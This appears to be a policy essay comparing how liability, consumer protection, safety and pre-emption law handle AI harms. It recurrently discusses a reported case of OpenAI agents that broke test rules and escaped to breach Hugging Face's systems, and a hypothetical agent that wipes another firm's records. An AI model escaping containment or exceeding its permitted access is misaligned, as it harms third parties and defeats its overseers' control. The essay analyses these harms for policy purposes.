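| FTC | Possible unfair or deceptive practices | A business practice that may harm consumers | A misleading claim that matters, or substantial injury that meets the unfairness test | Long-term order on conduct, with fines for disobeying it | Demands sent 14 October |
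| Senate | None needed | A subject for legislation | Nothing | Testimony, publicity and new law | Deadlines for answers passed; liability bill introduced |
| EU AI Office | Possible failure to assess and reduce systemic risk | A model on the EU market or, in a disputed reading, an escape that affects it | Inadequate assessment or safeguards | Corrective measures, restrictions and fines of up to 3 percent of turnover | Assessing replies; no formal proceedings yet |

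None of these responses is likely to compensate Hugging Face's users. LASST asks only for an injunction, and any penalties would normally go to governments. A small company that spent a week checking its files and replacing its passwords would need to bring its own claim, which would be hard to win because its loss would be purely financial.

None of the responses enforces a general duty to warn the victim either. Hugging Face detected the agents itself and announced the breach four days before OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved. Even if OpenAI had reported the earlier warnings to a regulator, Hugging Face might not have learned of them in time.

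The largest gap is the 45 days between the first warning on 26 May and the attack on 10 July. Only OpenAI knew that its agents were breaking the rules, and its staff decided whether to continue. The Commission says it doesn't enforce the Act during testing, and the American inquiries began after the damage. A European energy regulator can inspect a power company that has reported nothing, but no outside authority had a comparable routine power to inspect and stop OpenAI's test.

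## What changed when AI rules moved between bodies of law

If the legal framework shapes a rule, moving the rule to another framework should change the duty, the enforcer or the remedy. California, Colorado and the federal government have each dropped or rewritten a major AI rule since 2024, so the versions can be compared. The comparisons are rough, because elections, lawsuits and lobbying can also change a rule that stays in the same framework.

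### California's two bills

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have combined safety duties for AI developers with liability for catastrophic harm. SB 53, which became law in 2025, addresses much the same risk by requiring developers to publish their plans for handling severe risks and to report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

If a model helped someone kill 60 people and a court valued the harm at $600 million, a law like SB 1047 could have made a developer that had neglected its safety duties pay on that scale. Under SB 53, a developer that published its framework, followed it and reported the deaths on time may owe nothing, however weak the framework was. The families would have to sue under ordinary product liability or negligence law.

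Both bills concern catastrophic harm and put the duty on the developer. The later bill dropped the special liability, which removed most of the financial threat. This weakens deterrence for harm of $600 million, because the largest developers could pay damages of that size.

The veto is the simplest explanation for the change. A governor can veto any kind of bill, and after the first one failed, its supporters needed a text the governor would sign. Companies also had good reason to prefer the second bill, because publishing a plan costs them far less than paying for a catastrophe. Politics therefore accounts for most of the switch from liability to disclosure. The legal framework explains the consequences of that switch. The state now learns more before a disaster, and SB 53 gives the victims no new claim afterwards.

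### Colorado's rewrite

Colorado's 2024 AI law dealt with algorithmic discrimination, such as when a hiring tool marks down women. This is a civil rights concern, but the Colorado General Assembly wrote the law as consumer protection and left enforcement to the state attorney general. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* reports that businesses criticised the law's broad duties to manage risks and assess impacts. In May 2026, before any court had ruled on the law, the legislature replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

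| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk named | Algorithmic discrimination | Automated decisions that people can't understand or correct |
| Main duties | Managing risks and assessing impacts | Notices, explanations, correction of data and human review |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, after a chance to fix most breaches |
| Legal frame | Consumer protection | Consumer protection |

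The new law covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. Suppose a Denver employer uses software to rank applicants and rejects one of them on 10 March 2027:

1. The employer must already have posted a clear notice that it uses such software. The software's developer must have told the employer about the tool's intended uses, known limits and types of training data.
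2. By 9 April, the employer must tell the applicant in plain language what it decided and what part the software played.
3. The applicant can correct false personal data and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the power to override the decision and can't simply defer to the software.
4. If the employer ignores these duties, the attorney general can sue it for a deceptive trade practice. The employer normally gets 60 days to fix the problem first, unless the breach was knowing or repeated.

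The new law is framed as consumer protection. A job applicant doesn't buy anything from an employer, so the law defines "consumer" to include employees and applicants. A rejected applicant can't sue under the new law because only the attorney general can enforce it. The legislature set aside $46,190 for enforcement in the first budget year and assumed the attorney general's office would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

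Discrimination has partly moved back to civil rights law. An applicant who suspects bias can sue under the state's existing anti-discrimination statutes, and the new law sets out how courts divide liability between the employer and the developer. If a court awards $100,000 and finds the employer 70 percent at fault, the employer owes $70,000 and the developer owes $30,000. The developer is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the developer had intended, advertised or agreed to. A contract can't shift the developer's share to the employer.

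EPIC objected that Colorado's rewrite removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the law now focuses on what AI systems do to people instead of on the technology. The law's text supports EPIC on the main point, because it doesn't require anyone to test a tool for bias. An applicant can learn that software ranked her 400th but not that it ranks women lower on average, which she would need to know for a discrimination claim. She might get that evidence from the employer's records, but only after suing.

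Colorado's 2024 AI law and its replacement are both consumer protection laws with the same enforcer, so the legal framework can't explain why the duties changed. Several other causes are possible. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April 2026, and the US Justice Department also sued. FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May and the governor signed it on 14 May, which looks like a reaction to the lawsuits.

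But by then a task force convened by the governor had been working on the new policy for six months, as the Colorado House Democrats pointed out when the bill passed. The retreat therefore began before xAI sued, and the suits can at most have sped it up. The task force aimed to balance the interests of businesses and consumers, so business opposition is probably the main cause of the retreat.

That pressure continues. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology companies, banks and others have asked the attorney general to revisit the proposed detailed rules, partly because the rules would leave them so little time to comply.

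### The federal duty to report training runs

President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a national defence statute, to make developers tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations. Congress did not vote on this duty, either when it was created or when President Trump ended it by revoking the order in January 2025.

The 2024 election explains the timing. The defence statute let Biden act without waiting for Congress, but a president can remove a duty that depends on an order as easily as create one. The duty was easy to remove more because it depended on an order than because it came under defence law. An order under a trade statute would have been just as easy to revoke, whereas Congress would have had to vote to repeal a reporting duty written into a defence statute.

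Trump's policy later moved part of the way back. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its hacking abilities. The voluntary reviews in Trump's June order would give the government 30 days with a frontier model before its release, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. Seventeen months after removing a duty to report, the administration was asking to see the models themselves, because of a new model's abilities and without any change in the law.

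The order is no longer in force, but its threshold of 10^26 operations reappears in the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill applies to developers in interstate or foreign commerce, so it depends on Congress's power over trade instead of a defence statute. A developer above the threshold would have to publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, and notify a new official in the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents.

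Companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and have revenue above $50 million, would also need a public safety framework and a yearly independent audit. Those that spend $10 billion and have revenue above $5 billion would need a licensed outside body to continuously assess whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Much of this resembles California's law, including the threshold for a catastrophe, but the enforcement is much stronger, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If a court treats a report that is 60 days late as a single violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 million in California and $60 million under the bill.

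The bill would make more of the information public than the 2023 order did. That fits a move away from defence law, where officials usually keep what they learn confidential. But the change of legal framework is only one possible reason, because the bill's sponsors also had three more years of evidence and could copy from SB 53.

The bill's emergency powers are clearer evidence that the choice of legal framework matters. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a new finding. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk.

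The June 2026 directive to Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals relied on export control law. Under the bill, an official who had the same choice of powers but feared a catastrophe would have to use the emergency procedure instead. The developer could then demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could go to court afterwards. Export control law gives developers much less protection of this kind.

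### The dispute over pre-emption

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law, either because Congress writes this into a statute or because a court finds that the two conflict. Supporters want a single national rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA assumes would come from faster AI adoption. The estimate is therefore mostly a forecast of economic growth and gives little information about what it costs a company to comply with 50 sets of rules.

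Congress has so far refused. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said Republicans would try to add a ban to the annual defence bill, according to Common Dreams. No such ban became law, and the administration turned to its own powers:

- In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones.
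- In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July, the FTC sought comments on a statement that federal law implicitly overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state law. It is right about the president, who can tell government lawyers to sue but can't repeal a state's statute by order. The FTC's theory is harder to dismiss, because a federal statute can override a conflicting state law even without an explicit provision. But courts decide whether there is a conflict, and a policy statement can't settle that question. State trade practices laws have also long operated alongside the federal law the FTC enforces.

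The FTC's theory also reverses the usual role of consumer protection law. Colorado used that body of law to regulate AI, and the FTC proposes to use it to stop Colorado. Oddly, the proposal specifically mentions Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already voted to replace, as Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

White House pressure can stop a state AI bill even without a legal power to pre-empt it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, died in the Utah Senate after a letter from the administration. Opposing the White House didn't end Fiefia's career, since he then defeated a sitting state senator. Other states regulated AI despite the pressure. CT Mirror's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are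 forging ahead* (2026) reports that Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in May, even though CCIA had asked for a veto, and that by June states were increasingly regulating AI.

### Which state laws would survive

Obernolte and Trahan have proposed three versions of pre-emption in six months. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers the first, a discussion draft from June. The draft would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on what happens once a model is in use. The July bill is narrower and bars new state obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed turning this into "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people better than the federal one would stand.

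The table applies the three versions to four kinds of state rule, on the assumption that the November version keeps the July bill's exceptions:

| State rule | June draft | July bill | November proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and report incidents, as in California and New York | Barred for three years where it regulates development | Barred with no end date | Survives if more protective |
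| Keep hacking tests off the internet (hypothetical) | Barred for three years | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Tell rejected applicants about automated decisions, as in Colorado | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| General product liability, consumer protection and discrimination law | Probably survives | Survives | Survives |

The July bill also exempts laws that protect minors and rules for a state's own purchases of AI. Its summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law as targets. Companies and states could still argue over the meaning of "new", since a court might read a ban on new obligations as leaving existing ones in place.

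The second row matters because of the Hugging Face break-in. The June draft would have stopped states from writing rules for the stage of development at which OpenAI's agents escaped. Under the July bill, a state could probably still require containment, because that is not a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting requirement.

The legal framework affects a state rule most directly through pre-emption, because the framework can decide whether the rule survives. If Texas passed a statute requiring the independent evaluation that it wants a court to impose on OpenAI, the July bill would probably override that statute. But the state's lawsuit relies on a general law against deceptive practices, which the bill preserves, so a judge might still be able to order the same evaluation. State legislators who expect pre-emption therefore have a reason to put AI duties into general consumer or liability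 law, and attorneys general have a reason to keep suing under it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, objects that the July bill would override state laws immediately although the federal system of private assessors would take years to build. It also warns that loose drafting could remove protections for patients and consumers. Delaying pre-emption until the federal duties apply would easily fix the first problem. Bullock similarly judged the June draft harmful on balance because it overrode so much state law, though he considered it the best federal safety framework yet proposed.

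A federal floor would answer most of these objections but create a new dispute over which state laws meet it. Suppose federal law required incident reports within 10 days, and a state allowed 15 days but covered twice as many kinds of incident. The state would call its law more protective, a developer would call it weaker because of the longer deadline, and a court would have to decide. A floor would also help companies less, since they would still have to follow the strictest state's rule on each point.

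As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws as a group, and neither the Justice Department's task force nor the FTC's theory has led to a court ruling that does. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. Trahan has published an outline of the new version but not the full text. The present Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill. According to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Democrats will then control both chambers.

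Trahan announced the floor on 19 November, about two weeks after the elections. The new balance of power probably explains much of that shift, but not the earlier one, when the sponsors narrowed the June clause after seven weeks of comments from interested groups, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. Lobbying and votes have determined how much state law each version would override, but in every version the sponsors have drawn the line by legal category, treating duties specific to AI developers differently from general law.

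### China as a contrast

China regulates generative AI services largely through content control and network security law. Content rules govern what a service tells its users. A chatbot that repeated a banned political claim could break such a rule even if the claim were true, nobody were injured and the company had advertised the chatbot honestly. In the United States, neither a product liability lawyer nor an attorney general would have much of a case over that claim, and the First Amendment would bar most attempts to forbid it.

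The contrast shows how much rules for similar technology can differ, but it is weaker evidence than the American cases that the choice of legal framework caused the difference. China's government controlled online speech long before chatbots existed, and it would probably have wanted to control chatbots' output under any body of law. The same political aim may therefore explain both the choice of framework and the content of the rules.

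The legal framework could still matter for risks that don't involve public speech. A rule about what users may read is poorly suited to an agent that escapes during a private test, because the agent may never have answered a user. A duty to contain the agent fits more naturally in network security law.

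## Which harms each body of law can handle

A legislature that could put an AI rule into several bodies of law needs a way to tell which of them will work. The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared lawsuits after harm with safety rules before it, using four considerations:

1. Knowledge. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which makes sense if the company understands the risk better than the state does. A regulator that knows less may demand too much or too little.
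2. Ability to pay. A company has less reason to prevent harm that it could never pay for.
3. The chance of a suit. Victims may not know who harmed them, or may have lost too little to sue.
4. Administrative cost. Regulators have to check companies that never cause harm, whereas courts act only after an accident. But each lawsuit is expensive. Shavell notes in *Liability for Accidents* (2008) that, by several estimates, the system costs at least a dollar for every dollar that victims receive.

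Shavell concluded that existing law broadly follows this logic. It leaves typical accidents mainly to the courts and regulates serious hazards to health and the environment.

It is harder to judge who knows most about the risks of AI than about those of most products. A developer knows its own model best, but a government may know more about what would help someone build a weapon, because some of that information is secret. Two opposing arguments about when the law should act are each right about some harms. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated checks cannot identify in advance harms that appear only once people use a system, so the law also needs remedies afterwards. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) reports the opposite argument, that AI harms can stay latent, which leaves nobody with an injury to sue over.

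### A company that cannot pay

Suppose a developer has assets of $10 billion, and its model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm:

- expected harm per year: $1 trillion × 0.01 = $10 billion
- expected liability per year: $10 billion × 0.01 = $100 million

The company can lose only what it has, so it bears just one cent of every dollar of expected harm. A safeguard that cost $1 billion a year and halved the risk would spare other people $5 billion a year in expected harm but save the company only $50 million. A company that considered only the damages it might owe would not buy the safeguard. It might also go ahead with a model that earned $2 billion a year, even though the expected harm is $10 billion a year. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the similar example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that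 could cause billions in losses.

The standard of liability makes some difference. As the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a company facing bankruptcy either way has no reason under strict liability to prefer a release that risks $1 trillion in harm to one that risks $5 trillion. Under negligence, it might escape liability by being careful. He offers an example in which a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion in harm and can choose among three safety programmes:

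| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Company's expected liability, if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but under strict liability the company would choose the basic one, at a total cost of $60 million. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives it a significant incentive to do more. That is true if a court would excuse a company with the advanced programme, because the company would then pay $50 million instead of $60 million. If the court would excuse only the comprehensive programme, which costs $200 million, the company would stay with the basic one. Negligence could therefore lead the company to adopt the advanced programme, but not the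 comprehensive one.

A pending lawsuit can even encourage recklessness. A company that has caused a ruinous accident has little left to lose, so it may rush to release something profitable enough to save it. Ramakrishnan calls this a gamble for resurrection.

### Compulsory insurance

The developer with $10 billion in assets would be unlikely to insure itself fully by choice. A fair premium for $1 trillion of cover would be $10 billion a year, and $9.9 billion of that would cover losses beyond what the company could pay itself, so the state would have to make insurance compulsory.

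*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows how compulsory insurance can improve safety. If the law required $500 billion of cover, a fair premium would be $5 billion a year. The safeguard that halves the risk would cut the premium by $2.5 billion, so it would be worth its $1 billion price.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is in place and how much it helps. Otherwise the premium stays the same whatever the company does, and being insured gives it less reason to be careful. Shavell finds that it may then be better to require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. *Operational Agency* (2026) predicts that AI insurers will learn to reward specific safety practices, as cyber insurers have begun to do. But it cites research showing that cyber insurers have struggled to identify which security controls reduce risk most.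 Cyber insurers at least have many past claims to study, whereas an insurer of AI catastrophes would have none.

It is also unclear who could provide so much cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that frontier developers form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. Its members would have good reason to inspect one another. Catastrophe bonds could add money from investors, who would lose it if a specified disaster occurred. The rest of the industry could also be liable for what a bankrupt developer couldn't pay. But five developers with $10 billion each could pay only 5 percent of a $1 trillion loss. The comparable American arrangement for nuclear reactors covers about $16 billion.

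A cap on liability would make insurance easier to sell. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours strict, capped liability that falls only on the developer, for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. But victims or taxpayers would bear any loss above the cap, and the developer would have no financial reason to prevent it.

Insurance and asset requirements can also exclude small companies whose work is worth its risks, so Shavell finds that the best asset requirement is lower than the full harm. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, reply that a complete ban may be best if the people who can't pay control the size of an accident rather than its likelihood. AI developers have some control over both, since better safeguards make an accident less likely and limits on who can use a model may make it smaller.

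### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay some damages for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. If a model caused a smaller accident that could have been a disaster, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer had taken.

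Suppose the developer with $10 billion in assets has a 10 percent chance each year of such a near miss. For the expected penalty to equal the $10 billion of expected harm, the award would have to be $100 billion ($10 billion ÷ 0.1), ten times what the developer owns. Since it can pay only $10 billion, the expected penalty is $1 billion a year. That is ten times its ordinary expected liability but a tenth of the expected harm, so the developer's inability to pay limits this remedy too.

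Weil therefore combines punitive damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a description of his talk by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. These insurance requirements fit awkwardly with punitive damages, because some American states forbid insurance against such damages. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that limiting or barring punitive damages, the opposite of what Weil wants, would make AI liability easier to insure.

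American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be lawful. If the near miss caused $50 million in damage, a $100 billion punitive award would be 2,000 times the compensation.

The proposal also depends on near misses happening. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give such warnings. If a model helped someone make a pathogen, the first sign might be an epidemic. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents that trigger penalties without making a large one less likely. Weil also thinks it would be neither feasible nor appropriate to hold a laboratory liable for the results if its progress pushes rivals to take more risks.

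Ramakrishnan worries most that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers. A very large penalty for a near miss would make developers more tempted to hide one. He suggests extra damages for developers that failed to look for harms or to hire independent evaluators, but doubts that any such change would be enough.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the view that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Ramakrishnan once gave tort law a larger role too. In 2024 he thought detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared, but by 2026 he wrote that they were emerging and that rules that apply before harm occurs were urgent. Weil's approach looks most useful for risks that produce accidents of many sizes, such as AI agents that break into computers, but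 it is a poor main defence against a pandemic.

### Matching law to the four kinds of harm

| Harm | Who knows most about the risk? | Can the company pay? | Would victims sue? | Main legal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's advice injures a patient | Developer | Usually | Often | Product liability |
| A hiring tool ranks women lower | Developer and employer | Usually | Rarely | Checks by a regulator, with equality law |
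| An agent wipes another company's records | Developer | Usually | Yes, if they can trace the agent | Negligence |
| A model helps cause a catastrophe | Developer and government each know part | No | Too late to prevent it | Safety checks before release, and arms control across borders |

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes making tort law the main way to govern frontier development but accepts that it suits ordinary harms reasonably well. An injured patient, for example, usually knows about the injury and has a claim large enough to interest a lawyer. Consumer protection law can help earlier, by stopping false safety claims.

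The hiring tool is different because its victims are unlikely to sue. Suppose 10,000 women each lose an opportunity worth $2,000, and a lawsuit costs $20,000. The total harm is $20 million, but nobody has a financial reason to sue alone. Shavell's usual answer is to raise damages to offset the chance of escaping them, so if one victim in 20 sues, the company should pay that victim 20 times the loss. If nobody knows about the bias, nobody will sue, so no multiple is large enough and a regulator has to look for it.

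Equality law is still necessary, because Shavell's method adds up costs and benefits regardless of who gains and who loses. A tool that saves employers $30 million and costs women $20 million passes that test, but may be unlawful discrimination. If a public body uses the tool, human rights law also requires the state to justify that use.

The company that lost its records knows what happened to it and can probably afford a lawyer. Product liability is a poor fit because the company's loss is financial and the agent may have escaped from an internal test. Ramakrishnan would rely on negligence, with two changes. Courts would allow claims for some financial losses when a model does something closely resembling serious human wrongdoing. They would also treat such behaviour as a malfunction, so a jury could find the developer careless without further evidence. He points out that many experts who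 could testify have worked for AI developers or depend on them for access to models.

Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* says OpenAI should probably face liability if its model escaped from a test and defrauded strangers. But victims can't sue until they know whose model it was, so incident reports would help them only if officials had to pass that information on. If the target were a power company, the company's own security duties could also limit the damage.

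Liability law is poorly suited to catastrophes because the developer could not pay the damages, and this matters more than the developer knowing the risks better than a regulator does. Safety law can require tests before release, and regular inspections like those used for infrastructure could cover dangerous work inside the laboratory. Arms control is necessary where the developer is in another country or is itself a state, because domestic regulators have little power in those cases. Human rights law can at most push a government to regulate.

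### Minimum rules with liability above them

Most of these harms need more than one body of law. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that either liability or regulation can be the better choice when only one is used, but that using both is generally best. Regulators don't know enough about each company's risk, and liability is a weaker deterrent because companies may escape suits or be unable to pay.

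Suppose a regulator requires $10 million of testing for every medical chatbot. One company's chatbot also recommends insulin doses, and another $5 million of tests would prevent $12 million of injuries. The company knows this, but the regulator doesn't. The company will run the extra tests if it expects to pay for more than $5 million of those injuries, so liability can work even if only half the victims sue. Lawsuits alone would give a start-up with $1 million in assets little reason to run any of the tests, so the regulator's requirement matters more for the start-up.

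Sharkey proposes combining review before sale with lawsuits afterward for AI, as American drug regulation does. The Food and Drug Administration reviews a drug before sale, and patients can sue over dangers that emerge later. She quotes the Supreme Court's observation that the agency has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs. She sees product liability as a transitional measure until comparable rules for AI exist.

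Safety rules can also make lawsuits easier, as with the EU directive's presumption of defect. Many American courts similarly treat the breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself. Specific rules help claimants most, because it is easier to prove that a company skipped a required test than that its safeguards were not "appropriate".

### Compliance as a shield

Companies often ask for a rule that anyone who complied with the safety requirements cannot be liable. American courts generally treat compliance as evidence of care but not as a complete defence. Under the EU directive, compliance with legal requirements is a defence only if it caused the defect. Companies sometimes get much stronger protection. For example, the US Supreme Court has held that federal approval of certain medical devices pre-empts many state claims over their safety.

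If complying with regulations fully protected companies from liability, they would have no reason to do more than the minimum. The maker of the insulin chatbot, for example, would save $5 million by skipping the extra tests, and patients would suffer $12 million in injuries.

A liability shield may be justified where fear of lawsuits might keep a very valuable product off the market. The United States largely protects vaccine makers from suits over side effects, but it compensates injured people from a fund financed by a tax on each dose. A similar fund for medical AI would be fairer than a shield alone, although developers would still lose some of their incentive to improve their products.

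How much protection from liability a company gets should depend on who checked the product and what they checked it for. If a competent outside body examined the insulin calculations, a court has good reason to give weight to its approval. The EU's self-assessment for hiring tools would be a poor basis for immunity, and so would a published safety plan that the company wrote itself.

### The costs of overlap and the case for redundancy

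Overlapping laws cost money even when they work, since a developer may have to report one incident to several authorities. Laws can also conflict, for example if a privacy rule requires a company to delete users' conversations while an investigator tells it to keep them. Legislators then have to say which duty prevails.

A regulator and a court can reach different findings about the same AI system without contradicting each other. A safety regulator might accept a hiring tool's overall error rate while a court finds the tool discriminatory, because these are separate questions. But if a regulator approves a safeguard after careful study and a jury then finds the same safeguard defective, the company has no clear standard to follow.

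Several penalties for the same harm can also add up to too much. Suppose an accident causes $10 million of harm, and a court, a safety regulator and a state attorney general each make the company pay $10 million. If all three payments are certain, the company would spend up to $30 million to prevent $10 million of harm, or might withdraw a useful product. If each payment has a one-in-three chance, the expected total is $10 million, which matches the harm. Overlapping penalties are therefore excessive mainly where enforcement is reliable, and authorities can correct for this by taking earlier payments into account.

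The argument for redundancy is that any single regulator can fail through lack of staff, political pressure or bad information. The legal scholar Noam Kolt recommends combining diverse regulatory strategies whose failures are not correlated. If three authorities each miss a dangerous practice 30 percent of the time, and their failures are independent, all three miss it only 2.7 percent of the time (0.3³).

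Now suppose all three rely on the developer's own report, which leaves out the danger 20 percent of the time. When the report does mention the danger, each authority still overlooks it 12.5 percent of the time, independently of the others. Each one's overall failure rate is still 30 percent, but the chance that all three fail is much higher:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 20 percent

A fourth authority that reads the same report would barely help. An inspector who can test the model, a court that can order disclosure, or a whistleblower protected from dismissal would help much more. To reduce duplication, governments could therefore let developers submit a single incident report to all the authorities, as long as some of those authorities can also collect their own evidence.
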